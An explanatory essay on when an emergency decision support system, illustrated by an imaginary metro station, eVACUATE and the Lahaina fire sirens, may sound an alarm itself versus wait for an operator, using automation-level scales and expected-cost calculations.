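# When a decision support system may sound an alarm on its own and when it must wait for its operator

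## What an advisory system does and what acting alone means

An advisory system is a computer system that watches for danger, interprets the data it collects and recommends actions to an operator, the person on duty who can act on the advice. Engineers also use the broader term decision support system. They build these systems for airports, stadiums, ships and stations, where sensors produce more data than a few people can follow. Bad advice can mislead the operator, but nothing happens until somebody acts on it. Design is harder when the same software also controls sirens, doors, signs or train signals, because somebody must decide which of these it may operate without a person's approval. Most importantly, they must decide whether it may sound a general alarm, which alerts everyone in an area, rather than only warn the operator.

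An imaginary underground railway station has an advisory system that monitors smoke, gas and crowd density. At 8.20 on a weekday morning, a detector at the end of platform 2 picks up smoke while about 600 people are on the platform. The system can either just show the operator a warning, with a picture from the nearest camera, or sound the general alarm itself and start everyone moving towards the stairs. If there is a fire, people could die while the operator checks. If the smoke came from a hot brake, the alarm would send about 600 people up a crowded staircase unnecessarily, and some could fall.

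HUMANE was an EU project about networks of people and machines. Its *D2.1 Typology and method v1* (2015) notes that people may think it too risky to rely on a machine in a critical situation, but that they may have nothing else to rely on in a life-threatening one.

### eVACUATE, a real system of this kind

The imaginary station is close to a real case, eVACUATE, an EU-funded project to build a system that guides large crowds out of danger. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, it had 19 partners and ran for four years, until March 2017. The partners tried the system in a football stadium, in an airport, on a cruise ship and in a metro station in Bilbao.

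HUMANE took eVACUATE as a case study. *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications* (Engen, Pickering and Walland, 2016) lists the people involved as the public, the operational staff responsible for safety at the venue and, in extreme cases, the emergency services. *The HUMANE typology and method* (Engen and Følstad, 2017) divides the machines into the venue's own equipment, mostly sensors with no particular autonomy, and the decision support system that interprets the sensor data. Such a system would be useful in a stadium control room like the one an engineer described in a focus group (HUMANE, 2016), where two staff could not keep track of all the cameras.

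The system has two states, monitoring and emergency, which Eide, Pickering and colleagues (2016) profile in *Human-Machine Networks*. Activity is low in the monitoring state, when sensors send data, the software looks for anything unusual and the staff check its reports. In the emergency state, phones and intelligent signs join the network, the emergency services may connect to it, and both people and machines do far more. The HUMANE papers call the machines' share of this activity "machine agency", meaning what the machines can do and whom they can influence, without attributing intentions to them.

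Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) report in *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* that, in the emergency state, staff seek to control the agency of evacuees for safety reasons and the agency of machines for ethical reasons. Engen and Følstad argue that the machine's processes should be transparent and that decisions should stay with the staff instead of becoming fully automatic, because the staff will have to answer for whatever they decide based on the system's information.

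The evidence that staff want to keep the decision is thin. Følstad and colleagues drew on two focus groups with a total of eight project representatives, so they report what staff wanted as those representatives understood it. The paper also mentions that operators worried about their jobs, which gives them a second reason to want the system only to advise. The ethical argument for leaving the decision with the accountable person may still be right, but that person's wish to keep it isn't evidence that they will decide well or in time.

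Time matters because of a simple sum in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the project's closing account of its own work:

evacuation time = detection time + notification time + movement time

Notification time, the middle term, runs from the moment the system detects the threat to the moment people hear about it. An operator's check lengthens it, and an automatic general alarm cuts it to almost nothing. The other two terms stay the same whoever makes the decision. In the Bilbao trial, the partners tested evacuation with about 90 volunteers in a closed station at 1 a.m. CORDIS reports a 20% cut in evacuation time, and Intelligent Transport's *Trialling safety technology in Bilbao* reports 25%. Most of the saving seems to have come from shorter movement time, because exit signs changed to show the best route. The result therefore supports using the signs but doesn't help decide who should start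 the alarm.

### Four stages between the smoke and the siren

"Acting alone" needs a more exact meaning than everyday speech gives it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They split the work into four stages, any of which designers can leave fully manual, make fully automatic or place somewhere in between. At the station the stages look like this:

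1. Gathering information. Detectors sample the air, and cameras film the platform.
2. Analysing it. The software combines the smoke reading with the crowd density and estimates how likely a fire is and where it would spread.
3. Selecting an action. Somebody or something chooses between sending a member of staff to look, holding the next train outside the station and sounding the general alarm.
4. Carrying it out. The sirens start, the recorded message plays and the ticket gates open.

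An advisory system heavily automates the first two stages. At the third, it recommends an action and a person chooses. The fourth stage can be fully automatic even in a system that never acts alone. For example, the operator might press one button, after which the software starts the sirens, opens the gates and holds the trains. The software does nearly all the work, but a person chose the action. A system acts alone when it selects an action and carries it out with no new human decision in between.

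Følstad and colleagues interpret earlier experiments on levels of automation as showing that automating only the first two stages usually improves routine work without making people worse at coping when the automation fails.

### Ten levels, with the alarm as the example

The four stages show where the machine does the work. The level of automation is how much of a task the machine does without a new human decision. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the usual scale for this in 1978, and *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) reprints it. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the smoke on platform 2.

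| Level | What the computer does | The general alarm at the station |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator notices the smoke and sounds the alarm by hand |
| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a short list | The screen lists sending staff, holding trains and sounding the alarm |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen recommends the alarm, and the operator has to sound it |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The operator approves and the alarm sounds; without approval nothing happens |
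| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A countdown runs, and the alarm sounds at the end unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The alarm sounds at once, and the operator's screen shows why |
| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the person only on request (8), only if the computer decides to (9) or not at all (10) | The alarm sounds at once, perhaps with no explanation |

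The relevant rows for alarms are 4 to 7. Designers call level 5 confirmation, and level 6 gives the operator a veto window, a fixed time to stop an action that otherwise happens automatically. The top three levels differ only in what the operator learns afterwards. That difference matters less than it seems to for a siren, since anyone in the building will hear it, though an operator in a control room across town might not.

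An old-fashioned smoke detector wired straight to the bells also sits at level 7 or above on the scale, although people rarely call it autonomous. Such detectors have for decades triggered evacuations without an operator's approval.

Researchers still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025), which covers software that shares the work of exploring data with its user, found only five of the ten levels in the systems it reviewed. At the highest of these, the system acts and then informs the person. However, in their reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what people observe on the job. "Level 5" is therefore a sound description of what the designers built,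 but it does not establish whether the operator will examine the evidence before pressing "approve" or press it out of habit.

### One system, several levels

A level of automation applies to a single task, and most systems perform many. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that works at level 10 when it completes by itself an action its users have decided on, and then at level 4 when it suggests an insight they might draw from the data. The survey also criticizes many of the studies it covers for automating a whole analysis without first asking which parts needed it.

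eVACUATE's designers did divide the work. According to CORDIS, they left the decision to evacuate entirely to the operator. The system supports that decision with quite specific suggestions, such as which camera to open and which first responders are within about 20 metres of the incident and could go and check. When the operator starts an evacuation, that one command sets the connected equipment going. The public screens work in a similar way: the person in charge of security in the control room has to start them, and from then on they show instructions automatically. The exit signs go further, since the software can change them by itself when the incident develops and the safe route moves. A separate layer of simple rules can also act on sensor readings with no human involvement, and the designers recommend it only for actions that are not critical.

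That last condition is hard to apply. During a fire, a sign that sends a crowd to the wrong staircase could do as much harm as a false alarm, yet the software may change signs on its own. Perhaps the designers thought that an out-of-date sign is the greater danger once people are already leaving. That would be reasonable, but the word "critical" does not express it.

After the Bilbao trial, an audience member asked whether the evacuation changes automatically once the system has detected an incident. The answer depends on the action. The system can change the signs automatically, but it cannot decide to evacuate without the operator. "Autonomous" therefore describes an action, and an assessor who hears it applied to a whole product should ask which action the seller means.

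### Misses, false alarms and how often a warning is right

A warning system can miss a real emergency or raise a false alarm. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A more sensitive smoke detector, for example, detects smaller fires but also reacts to hot brakes more often. eVACUATE's future users asked for both "early warning" and "reduce false alarm", and CORDIS concedes that these requests appear to conflict. The designers attached a weight to each reported incident and let the operator judge its accuracy and severity. This works for warnings on a screen but not for an alarm that sounds by itself, because the software then needs a definite threshold.

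How often a warning is right depends on more than the detector. The base rate is how often real emergencies occur, before anyone looks at a sensor. The predictive value is the share of warnings that turn out to be real:

predictive value = real warnings ÷ all warnings

Suppose the station's smoke detectors never miss a fire but give 49 false warnings a year. If the station has one real fire a year, one warning in 50 is real, a predictive value of 2%. If an older station has the same detectors and the same number of false warnings from hot brakes, but five fires a year, five warnings in 54 are real, or about 9%. The predictive value is higher only because the older station has more fires. A supplier's statement that a detector "catches 99% of fires" therefore gives an operator little idea of how likely a warning is to be real.

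### Fixed thresholds and learned models

The station's smoke detector gives a warning when the density of smoke in its chamber passes a fixed threshold. The crowd monitor is more likely to use a learned model, a program that engineers train on many example pictures to estimate how dangerous the crowding is in a new one. The model gives its estimate as a score, and somebody still has to choose the score at which the system warns.

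Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and gives predictable output, with AI systems, which learn and give probabilistic output that depends on context. Xu adds that AI may do badly on data unlike its training data. In a station, such data might come from a carnival crowd in costume or a platform full of open umbrellas. Emergencies are a particular problem because examples are scarce, and eVACUATE's crowd researchers had early difficulty producing enough data on crowd behaviour to build their detection methods.

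This contrast is slightly overstated, however. If engineers stop training a model before they install it, it will normally give the same picture the same score every time, as a threshold detector would. But unlike with a threshold detector, they can't say beforehand which pictures will set it off. Xu's comparison also treats conventional machines as passive until a person activates them, but the smoke detector connected to the bells sounds the alarm on its own. Whether a system uses AI and whether it acts alone are separate questions. A designer may have good reason to let the simple detector trip the general alarm while the more sophisticated crowd monitor only advises.

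Emergency call centres are already bringing AI into the control room, mostly in advisory roles. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) reports research by the public-safety communications association APCO International and the technology company RapidSOS. The two-thirds figure covers both American centres that use AI and those only considering it. Their priorities are transcribing calls, translating them live and automating non-emergency calls. Transcription and translation belong to the first two of the four stages, gathering and analysing information. When non-emergency calls are automated, the software begins to deal with callers itself, but on the calls where a mistake should do the least harm.

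## Listing the system's actions and the harm each could do

The first step is to list every action the system can take, including those nobody intends it to take alone. If the software is connected to the exit gates, opening them belongs on the list.

The station has two platforms below a ticket hall. One operator is on duty in a control room, and four other staff are elsewhere in the building. The main staircase from platform 2 is at the same end as the detector that picked up smoke at 8.20, and a narrower emergency staircase is at the far end. The station is divided into zones, each with its own sirens, so the system can sound them on platform 2 only or everywhere at once. The system is also connected to the exit gates, the train signals, the smoke-extraction fans and the police.

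The table lists ten actions. The entries are rough judgements about an imaginary building, and the people who run a real one would probably dispute several of them.

| Action | People affected | Harm if wrong | Harm if late | Can anyone undo it? | Informs or commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | The operator | Wasted minutes, less trust in the next warning | Every later step starts late | Yes | Informs |
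| Page staff | One or two staff | They leave another post for nothing | Nobody looks at the smoke from close by | Yes, by calling them back | Commands, but staff can use their judgement |
| Sound one zone | About 600 people on platform 2 | Crowding and falls on the stairs | People stay beside a fire | The sound, yes; a fall, no | Commands |
| Sound the general alarm | Everyone in the station | Crowding and falls on all the stairs | People elsewhere learn of the fire from its smoke | The sound, yes; a fall, no | Commands |
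| Unlock exits | Anyone near the gates | People wander into unsafe areas | A crowd presses against a locked gate | Mostly | Commands equipment |
| Stop trains | Passengers along the line | Trains stand in tunnels | A train brings more people into the smoke | Yes, but the delays spread | Commands drivers |
| Start smoke extraction | Anyone in the path of the air | Fans draw smoke across an escape route | Smoke fills the stairs | The fans stop, but the smoke has moved | Commands equipment |
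| Call armed police | Anyone the officers take for a threat | Officers confront an innocent person | An attacker goes unchallenged | Only until officers arrive | Informs police, who decide how to respond |
| Silence an alarm | Everyone who was leaving | People stop or turn back during a fire | A needless evacuation lasts longer | The siren can restart, but fewer people may believe it | Commands equipment, and people may take it as news |
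| Give the all-clear | Everyone who has left | People walk back into danger | Passengers wait outside | Only until people go back in | Informs, and permits people to return |

Reversibility means whether people can undo an action, and how quickly. It depends on how far the effects have spread. The operator can stop a siren in a second but can't clear a packed staircase or mend a broken hip. A general alarm may be reversible for the first few seconds, while people are still looking round, but less so once they start to move.

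The last column matters because a person who receives information still has to decide what to do with it, and may notice that the system is wrong. For example, a staff member who receives a picture of a smoking brake can ignore a suggestion to evacuate. A fan or an electric lock carries out even a mistaken command.

### Raising an alarm and silencing one

The table suggests that raising the alarm and silencing it should be treated as separate functions. Waiting for a person before raising the alarm can lead to deaths, but waiting for one before silencing it usually just keeps passengers outside for longer. The main argument for letting a machine act alone is that delay is dangerous, so the argument is far weaker for silencing.

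The errors also differ in how easily people notice them. Hundreds of people hear a false general alarm, and staff go to find out what caused it. When a system wrongly silences a real alarm, it removes the signal that would have made somebody check.

Suppose the fire on platform 2 damages the detector, and its reading drops to zero. A system that can both raise and silence the alarm could turn off the sirens while the fire grows, because the reading would also drop to zero if the smoke had cleared. A system that can only raise the alarm would leave the sirens on.

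Permission to raise an alarm should never include permission to silence one, so the station should decide on the two separately and record each decision. Automatic silencing has some benefit, because a false alarm keeps pushing people onto the stairs for as long as it sounds. But once an alarm is sounding, the operator is already paying attention and can stop the sirens as soon as somebody on the platform reports that the cause was only a hot brake.

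Silencing the sirens also differs from giving the all-clear. The fire service might want them off while the station is still full of smoke, so that its crews can hear each other. If passengers take the quiet to mean that the danger is over, some will come back for their bags. A recorded message telling them to stay out would deal with this.

### Whether an alarm is harmless

Sounding the general alarm can put people in danger even when the alarm is right, because an evacuation has dangers of its own. At the station, most passengers would probably make for the main staircase, which they know but which is next to the smoke. A siren with no instructions could send several hundred people towards the fire. These dangers count against sounding the alarm at the slightest doubt, which would be reasonable if a false alarm wasted only time, as people who favour automatic alarms sometimes argue.

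People can also get stuck on the route. When a brush fire threatened Pā‘ia, a town on the Hawaiian island of Maui, in September 2025, people leaving by car met a queue about three-quarters of a mile long. Uechi (2025) reports in *New Pā‘ia siren expected in late 2026* that the queue eased after the owners of an old mill opened a gate and let cars through their land. A queue like this only delays people if the fire stays away from the road, but it can trap them if the fire reaches it. Two years earlier, some people died in their cars while trying to escape a fire in Lahaina, also on Maui.

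### Lahaina, August 2023

The Lahaina fire of 8 and 9 August 2023 killed at least 102 people and destroyed more than 2,000 buildings, according to Maui Now's *Fire Safety Research Institute report*. The town had outdoor warning sirens, but nobody sounded them. About a week later Herman Andaya, head of Maui's emergency management agency, defended this by saying that the sirens were mainly for tsunamis. The Maui News (2023) quoted him as saying that "the public is trained to seek higher ground" when they sound. The fire was coming down from the hills, so anyone who followed that training would have gone towards it.

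The investigation that Hawaii's attorney general commissioned casts doubt on whether officials weighed the harm an alarm could do and decided against it. In *Lahaina Fire Incident Analysis Report*, Kerber and Alkonis (2024) found no evidence that the county had discussed the sirens before or during the fires. Emergency staff told them that the subject did not come up that day. Their account of the sirens doesn't cite the fear that people would flee uphill as a reason for not sounding them. Andaya had also told Civil Beat, in *Maui Emergency Chief Defends Decision Not To Activate Warning Sirens* (2023), that "we just don't use sirens for fires".

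The fear therefore looks more like a defence offered afterwards than a reason for any decision made on the day, though it may have helped form the habit of keeping the sirens for tsunamis. Kerber and Alkonis found that officials had never used them for a wildfire that threatened buildings, and that a false missile alert in January 2018 had made some officials hesitant to use them for other emergencies. Yet the county's website listed fires among the sirens' uses. The state had also told the Maui office to consider sounding them, according to Civil Beat's *State Told Maui Emergency Office It Should Consider Sounding Sirens* (2023), although the county set the rules for who could sound them.

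It is far from clear that the sirens would have saved people. Test records listed only two of the five in the area as working, and Kerber and Alkonis think it very likely that those two would have failed as well, because they needed a mobile signal and the service kept dropping out. But Civil Beat describes the sirens as solar-powered and triggered by satellite, so they should have survived the power cut. Kerber and Alkonis are probably more reliable on this, since they had the maintenance records and interviewed the agencies' staff. They also doubt that residents and visitors would have known what the sound meant, though it might have prompted some to look for information.

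Silence also did harm. The county relied largely on phone alerts, but 62 of the 71 residents who answered the investigators' question said they had received no text about the wind and fire danger. These residents had taken part in discussions after the fire, so they are not a representative sample of the town. According to the Fire Safety Research Institute's *Full List of Findings and Recommendations* (2024), many people refused to leave even when told to, because they had seen no official notice of imminent danger. An official alarm can convince people who would ignore a neighbour. Nobody knows how many lives an alarm might have saved, and the Hawaiʻi Department of the Attorney General (2024) attributes the disaster to many interacting factors.

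Even plain information can do harm. About half an hour after the first report of the afternoon fire, the electricity company told the public to assume that fallen power lines were live and to stay at least 30 feet away. This is normally good advice, but lines were lying across the roads out of town. Kerber and Alkonis suggest that drivers who saw the notice may have held back from the lines, which would have slowed traffic.

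Hawaii has since tried to change the siren from a command to go uphill into a piece of information, in the table's terms. The state's emergency agency now says the sound means "seek more information", according to the Star-Advertiser. Andaya's successor told Maui Now that a siren is only a sound and that people have to turn on the radio for the message, so Maui won't sound one until it has a message ready to go with it.

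In the Pā‘ia fire, the first report came at 1.29 p.m., the evacuation order at 2.09 and the siren at 2.25, nearly an hour after the report. The agency's deputy head told Uechi that this sequence was deliberate, because a siren without information can cause confusion. Even with the siren and the messages, about 30% of the people officials told to leave did not want to go.

A station can avoid much of that delay. It has only a few exits, so the system's designers can record messages in advance, such as one telling passengers on platform 2 to use the emergency staircase. The system still has to choose the right message, and a wrong one could be worse than a bare siren because people have more reason to trust a message. The table should therefore replace "Sound the general alarm" with a separate row for each message.

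### Why a recommendation is more than a diagnosis

Two officials could agree about where a fire is and still disagree about whether to sound the sirens. In an advisory system, too, diagnosing a fire is separate from deciding whether to sound the alarm. If the system reports a fire on platform 2, staff can go and check whether there is one. After a year, an engineer can compare the system's diagnoses with what staff found and work out how often it was right.

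"Evacuate the station" can't be checked in the same way, because it also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the system estimates a 10% chance of fire. One designer thinks sending 600 people upstairs for nothing is a small harm, and sets the software to recommend evacuation. Another accepts the same estimate but has seen a fatal fall on a crowded staircase, and sets it to recommend that somebody go and look. Whichever version the station buys contains one designer's view of how bad each mistake would be, and there is no particular reason to expect the operator or the passengers to share it.

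If the screen shows only a recommendation, the operator may misjudge what the system is good at. An operator who keeps rejecting the advice to evacuate may decide that the system can't recognize a fire, when they actually disagree with it about the risk of falls. The screen should therefore show the system's estimate of the chance of fire separately from its recommendation, so that the operator can accept one and reject the other. Nobody can make that choice when the alarm sounds automatically, so the people who run the station need to agree beforehand on how serious each harm would be, and sign that agreement.

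The division isn't exact, because the threshold for showing the word "fire" also reflects someone's view of how much harm each kind of error does. But a badly chosen threshold for a warning on one screen mostly wastes the operator's time, while one for the general alarm can make a crowd move needlessly.

### Recent schemes for limiting machine authority

Several 2026 schemes limit what software may do on its own according to how serious a mistake would be and whether people could undo it. They cover computer security and company IT systems, so classifying an evacuation alarm under them takes some interpretation.

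The most detailed example is in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which concerns AI that writes, defends and tests software. Its five levels resemble a shorter version of the ten-level scale. L0 is manual work, L1 is advice and L2 is confirmation. At L3 the machine acts alone within limits a person set in advance, and people can stop it. At L4 it acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all.

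The highest level an action may have depends on how much harm it would do if wrong, how reversible it is, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether something independent can check it, and whether an attacker could manipulate its inputs. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it "converts an error into a cost".

The general alarm can't have L4, which requires low harm and a quick, automatic way to undo the action. It belongs at L2 if the operator has time to examine the evidence. If nothing independent can check the machine's judgement, it belongs at L1, because a mistake could do serious harm. The station's crowd monitor would probably be at L1, since no second instrument measures whether a crowd is dangerous.

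The hard case is a fast fire that leaves no time for review, with a second smoke detector of a different type confirming the first. Ghanem's rule for assigning levels allows L3 here, which would let the alarm sound by itself, because the rule requires only reversibility or a good independent check. But the description of L3 excludes this alarm, since it covers only reversible actions with limited consequences. Ghanem also writes that if an action falls outside the limits and can't wait for approval, the machine may not take it at all.

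The rule gives the better answer for a fire. Doing nothing in an office system often leaves things roughly as they were, but a fire in a station gets worse while the system waits, and a death from a late alarm is as irreversible as a death on the stairs during an evacuation. A designer who uses reversibility as a test should apply it to the harm of acting late as well as the harm of acting wrongly.

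Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, is stricter, requiring every action that software takes by itself to be explicitly authorized, continuously auditable and reversible. The proposal is conceptual and has no measurements to support it. Goujon intends it for the computer systems of large organizations, where it may be sensible. Applied literally in a station, it would forbid even the old smoke detector wired directly to the bells.

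*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) instead rates an AI system as a whole, from 1 to 3 on each of twelve points, including reversibility and how many people a mistake could harm. Irreversible effects and effects that reach the public each score 3. A single 3 puts the system in the highest of three risk tiers, whatever its other scores. Without this rule, a system with eleven 1s and one 3 would average about 1.2 and look safe.

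The general alarm alone would put the station's system in the top tier. That tier permits the alarm but calls for strict controls, such as validation by an outside body. Knowing the tier gives the designer little help with the table, because the system would be in the top one whether or not it could also silence alarms or call armed police. The scheme is more useful for identifying systems that need careful scrutiny than for deciding which of their actions to allow.

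So far, few of the newer AI systems used to run online services have much authority. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 such systems that use language models. Fourteen only advised, six could also investigate by themselves without changing anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two had been shown to improve results in a controlled comparison in live use. The paper distinguishes between what a system can do, what it may do, and the evidence that justifies the permission. So at the station, a good record of detecting fires supports trusting the system's diagnosis, but it doesn't establish that letting the system empty the building would make passengers safer.

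Ghanem reaches much the same conclusion as the table about silencing alarms. Ghanem always leaves disabling a safety control and signing off an incident to people, however quickly a machine could do them. Silencing an alarm is similar to disabling a safety control, and giving the all-clear is similar to signing off an incident, so a person would keep both powers even in a station where the general alarm sounds by itself.

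## Calculating whether the machine or the operator should decide

Once the people who run the station have agreed how serious each harm would be, arithmetic can help them choose between an automatic alarm and confirmation by the operator. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion based on expected value, the average result of a choice over many occasions. The designer needs the probability of a miss and of a false alarm for both the human and the machine. The base rate and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions also enter the sum, but they are the same whoever decides. If a correct decision counts as costing nothing, the sum is:

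expected cost = p × m × C_M + (1 − p) × f × C_F

Here p is the base rate, m is the share of real emergencies that get no alarm, and f is the share of safe periods in which an alarm sounds. C_M is the cost of a miss and C_F is the cost of a false alarm. The designer calculates the total with the machine's m and f, then with the human's, and gives the decision to whichever has the lower total. Sheridan and Parasuraman add that the method can compare modes of automation. The station needs that comparison because its machine monitors for fire whether it or the operator decides to sound the alarm.

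### The sum for the station

Suppose the station has a real emergency on one day in 1,000, so p is 0.001. The system misses 2% of emergencies and gives a false warning on 0.5% of ordinary days, or about twice a year. That is far better than the smoke detectors with 49 false warnings a year, because this warning appears only when several readings agree. Even so, only about 16% of the warnings are real:

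0.001 × 0.98 ÷ (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.16

Collision alarms in cars have the same problem, according to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997).

When the operator must confirm a warning before the alarm sounds, the operator approves 90% of the real warnings and 5% of the false ones. Both figures are assumptions that the station would have to replace with measurements of its own operators. A false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 1,000. The delay while the operator checks a real emergency does 100 units of harm, because the fire grows.

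| Average cost per day | Automatic alarm | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 0.020 | 0.118 |
| Delay in real emergencies | 0 | 0.088 |
| False alarms | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.025 | 0.206 |

The 0.118 is the probability that a fire gets no alarm because either the system or the operator misses it. The system catches 98% of fires and the operator approves the alarm for 90% of those, so 88.2% get an alarm and 11.8% don't.

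With these figures, the loss from waiting for confirmation is about eight times the loss from the automatic alarm. The operator stops 95% of the false alarms, but each one does little harm. Eliminating either the operator's delay or the operator's mistakes, but not both, would reduce the loss from confirmation to about 0.118, which is still more than the loss from the automatic alarm.

### How bad a false alarm has to be

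The result depends heavily on the price of a false alarm. If that price is C_F and everything else stays the same, the two daily costs are:

automatic alarm = 0.020 + 0.0050 × C_F

confirmation = 0.206 + 0.0002 × C_F

The two options are equally bad when C_F is about 39, and confirmation is better above that. The operator should therefore check first if a missed emergency is less than about 25 times as bad as a needless evacuation. People may find this ratio easier to judge than a value in units.

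A false alarm at 8.20 in the morning, with 600 people on the platform, could well do more than 39 times as much harm as one late at night. But a miss also does less harm when the station is nearly empty, so the ratio between the two harms may change much less than either of them. It probably does change somewhat, since a few people can use a staircase safely and a crowd may not be able to. The greater harm of a false alarm in the rush hour may therefore not be enough reason to require confirmation then and make the alarm automatic at night.

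If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, evacuating the station every day comes out slightly better than never sounding the alarm. With no alarm at all, the station would lose 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit a day. With daily evacuations, it would lose 0.999 × 1 = 0.999 units. But after a week, passengers would ignore the siren or stop using the station. The figure of 1 unit is believable only while false alarms are rare, because each one makes people less likely to respond to the next. The formula leaves this out, since it treats C_F as fixed.

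### The threshold for a single warning

The 16% is an average over all warnings. A thin trace of smoke at one detector and dense smoke at three both count as warnings, but danger is more likely in the second case. If the system can estimate P, the probability of danger for each warning, the same costs determine when it should sound the alarm.

1. If the alarm sounds, the expected cost is (1 − P) × C_F, because the alarm does harm only when there is no danger.
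2. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is P × C_M.
3. Sounding the alarm is cheaper when (1 − P) × C_F is less than P × C_M, which is the same as saying that P is greater than C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M).

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies this rule in security operations centres, where staff check warnings of attacks on computer systems. If a missed attack counts as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. For the station, where a miss counts as 1,000 and a false alarm as 1, it is about 0.1%. If a false alarm there counts as 50, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%. All three thresholds are far below one half. A designer who sets the system to act when fire is "more likely than not" in effect treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

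Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that an operator who followed the rule strictly, with no means of checking, would obey either every warning or none. People often follow alarms about as often as the alarms are right instead, so they follow about 80% if 80% are right. At the station, such an operator would pass 16% of warnings and, if unable to tell real from false, only 16% of the real ones. The loss with confirmation would then be about 0.86 units a day, nearly as bad as having no alarm.

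### Two thresholds, with the operator between them

So far the station has had to use the same arrangement for all warnings. With two thresholds, the system could instead act alone when its confidence is very high, refer doubtful warnings to the operator and stay silent about the rest.

Take a false alarm at 50 units, with the other figures unchanged. If the system refers a real warning, the operator wrongly dismisses it one time in ten, at a cost of 1,000, and otherwise passes it late, at a cost of 100. That averages 190 units. If the system refers a false warning, the operator passes it one time in 20, which averages 2.5 units. The expected cost of each choice then depends on the probability of fire:

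| Probability of fire | Sound the alarm | Refer to the operator | Stay silent | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2.7 | 1 | Stay silent |
| 5% | 47.5 | 11.9 | 50 | Refer |
| 16% | 42 | 32.5 | 160 | Refer |
| 40% | 30 | 77.5 | 400 | Sound the alarm |

The exact thresholds are about 0.3% and 20%. A warning with a 40% chance of being real is more likely to be false, but checking it is more dangerous than sounding the alarm, because people could be hurt during the delay or after a wrong dismissal. If a false alarm does only 1 unit of harm, the upper threshold falls to 0.5%, and the system should act alone on almost every warning it gives.

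Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, studied the same arrangement for uses such as fraud detection and medical triage. They fixed the number of cases that people could review and looked for the pair of thresholds that made the best use of those reviews. If both kinds of error are equally bad, people should review the cases closest to 50%, where the machine is least sure. In some regions of their simulations, which had 10,000 cases each, more review brought little improvement.

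Two of their assumptions don't fit the station. The first is that the most useful cases to review are those near 50%. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, those cases move down towards the alarm threshold. The second is that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Moving the upper threshold barely changed how many real cases they found. They attribute this to the machine being confident about most of those cases, but it follows from their formula whatever the machine's confidence, because a perfect reviewer finds every real case that the machine passes on. An operator who dismisses one real fire in ten will miss more fires each time the designer raises the upper threshold.

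The sensitivity of the warning and the operator's part in the decision also affect each other. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the best setting for a machine alone is generally not the best for the machine and its operator together. Suppose a more sensitive setting at the station cuts misses from 2% to 0.5% and raises false warnings from 0.5% to 0.8% of ordinary days. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 50 units, the expected loss with an automatic alarm rises from 0.27 to 0.40 units a day. With operator confirmation, it falls slightly, from 0.219 to 0.214, because the operator stops most of the extra false warnings. A supplier who tunes the detector before anyone has decided who will act on it may therefore choose the wrong setting.

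### Operators with too much to check

The 90% and 5% may hold for an operator who checks one warning in a quiet hour, but not for one who has to check ten at once. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, let the operator's error rates depend on the number of cases the machine refers. For each case they calculate a referral index:

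referral index = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the operator decides

If the machine refers seven cases to the operator, they should be the seven with the highest index. The machine calculates the total loss for each possible number of referrals and chooses the number with the lowest loss. Each extra referral leaves the operator less attention for the others, so a case worth checking on a quiet day may not be worth checking on a busy one.

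They tested this with people who classified objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. The first experiment measured how accuracy fell as the load rose from 6 to 15 objects in two minutes. Each object took about 12 seconds, so people managed about ten, and the machine classified the rest more or less at random. In the second experiment, which had valid data from 14 participants, the machine received 30 objects at a time and referred some to the person. The total loss from errors was clearly lower when it chose those objects by the index than when it referred seven objects at random.

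However, random referral is a weak baseline. In the simulations, choosing cases by the index but always referring the same number of them worked almost as well as the full method, so most of the gain seems to come from referring the right cases. The first experiment also excluded 10 of its 28 participants because they had completed less than 55% of their tasks. The experiment was meant to measure people under pressure, so excluding those who coped worst may make heavy loads look safer than they are.

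*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) treats referred cases as a queue. The best rule is again a threshold, but it changes with the length of the queue and the current reliability of the AI. Each new referral delays the others, so when the queue is long the machine should refer only the riskier cases. This works better for unrelated cases than for a fire, which can set off a dozen detectors within a minute, so that the queue is long because the danger is real. The station's system should combine those warnings into one case before measuring the queue, or it could treat a spreading fire as many unrelated cases.

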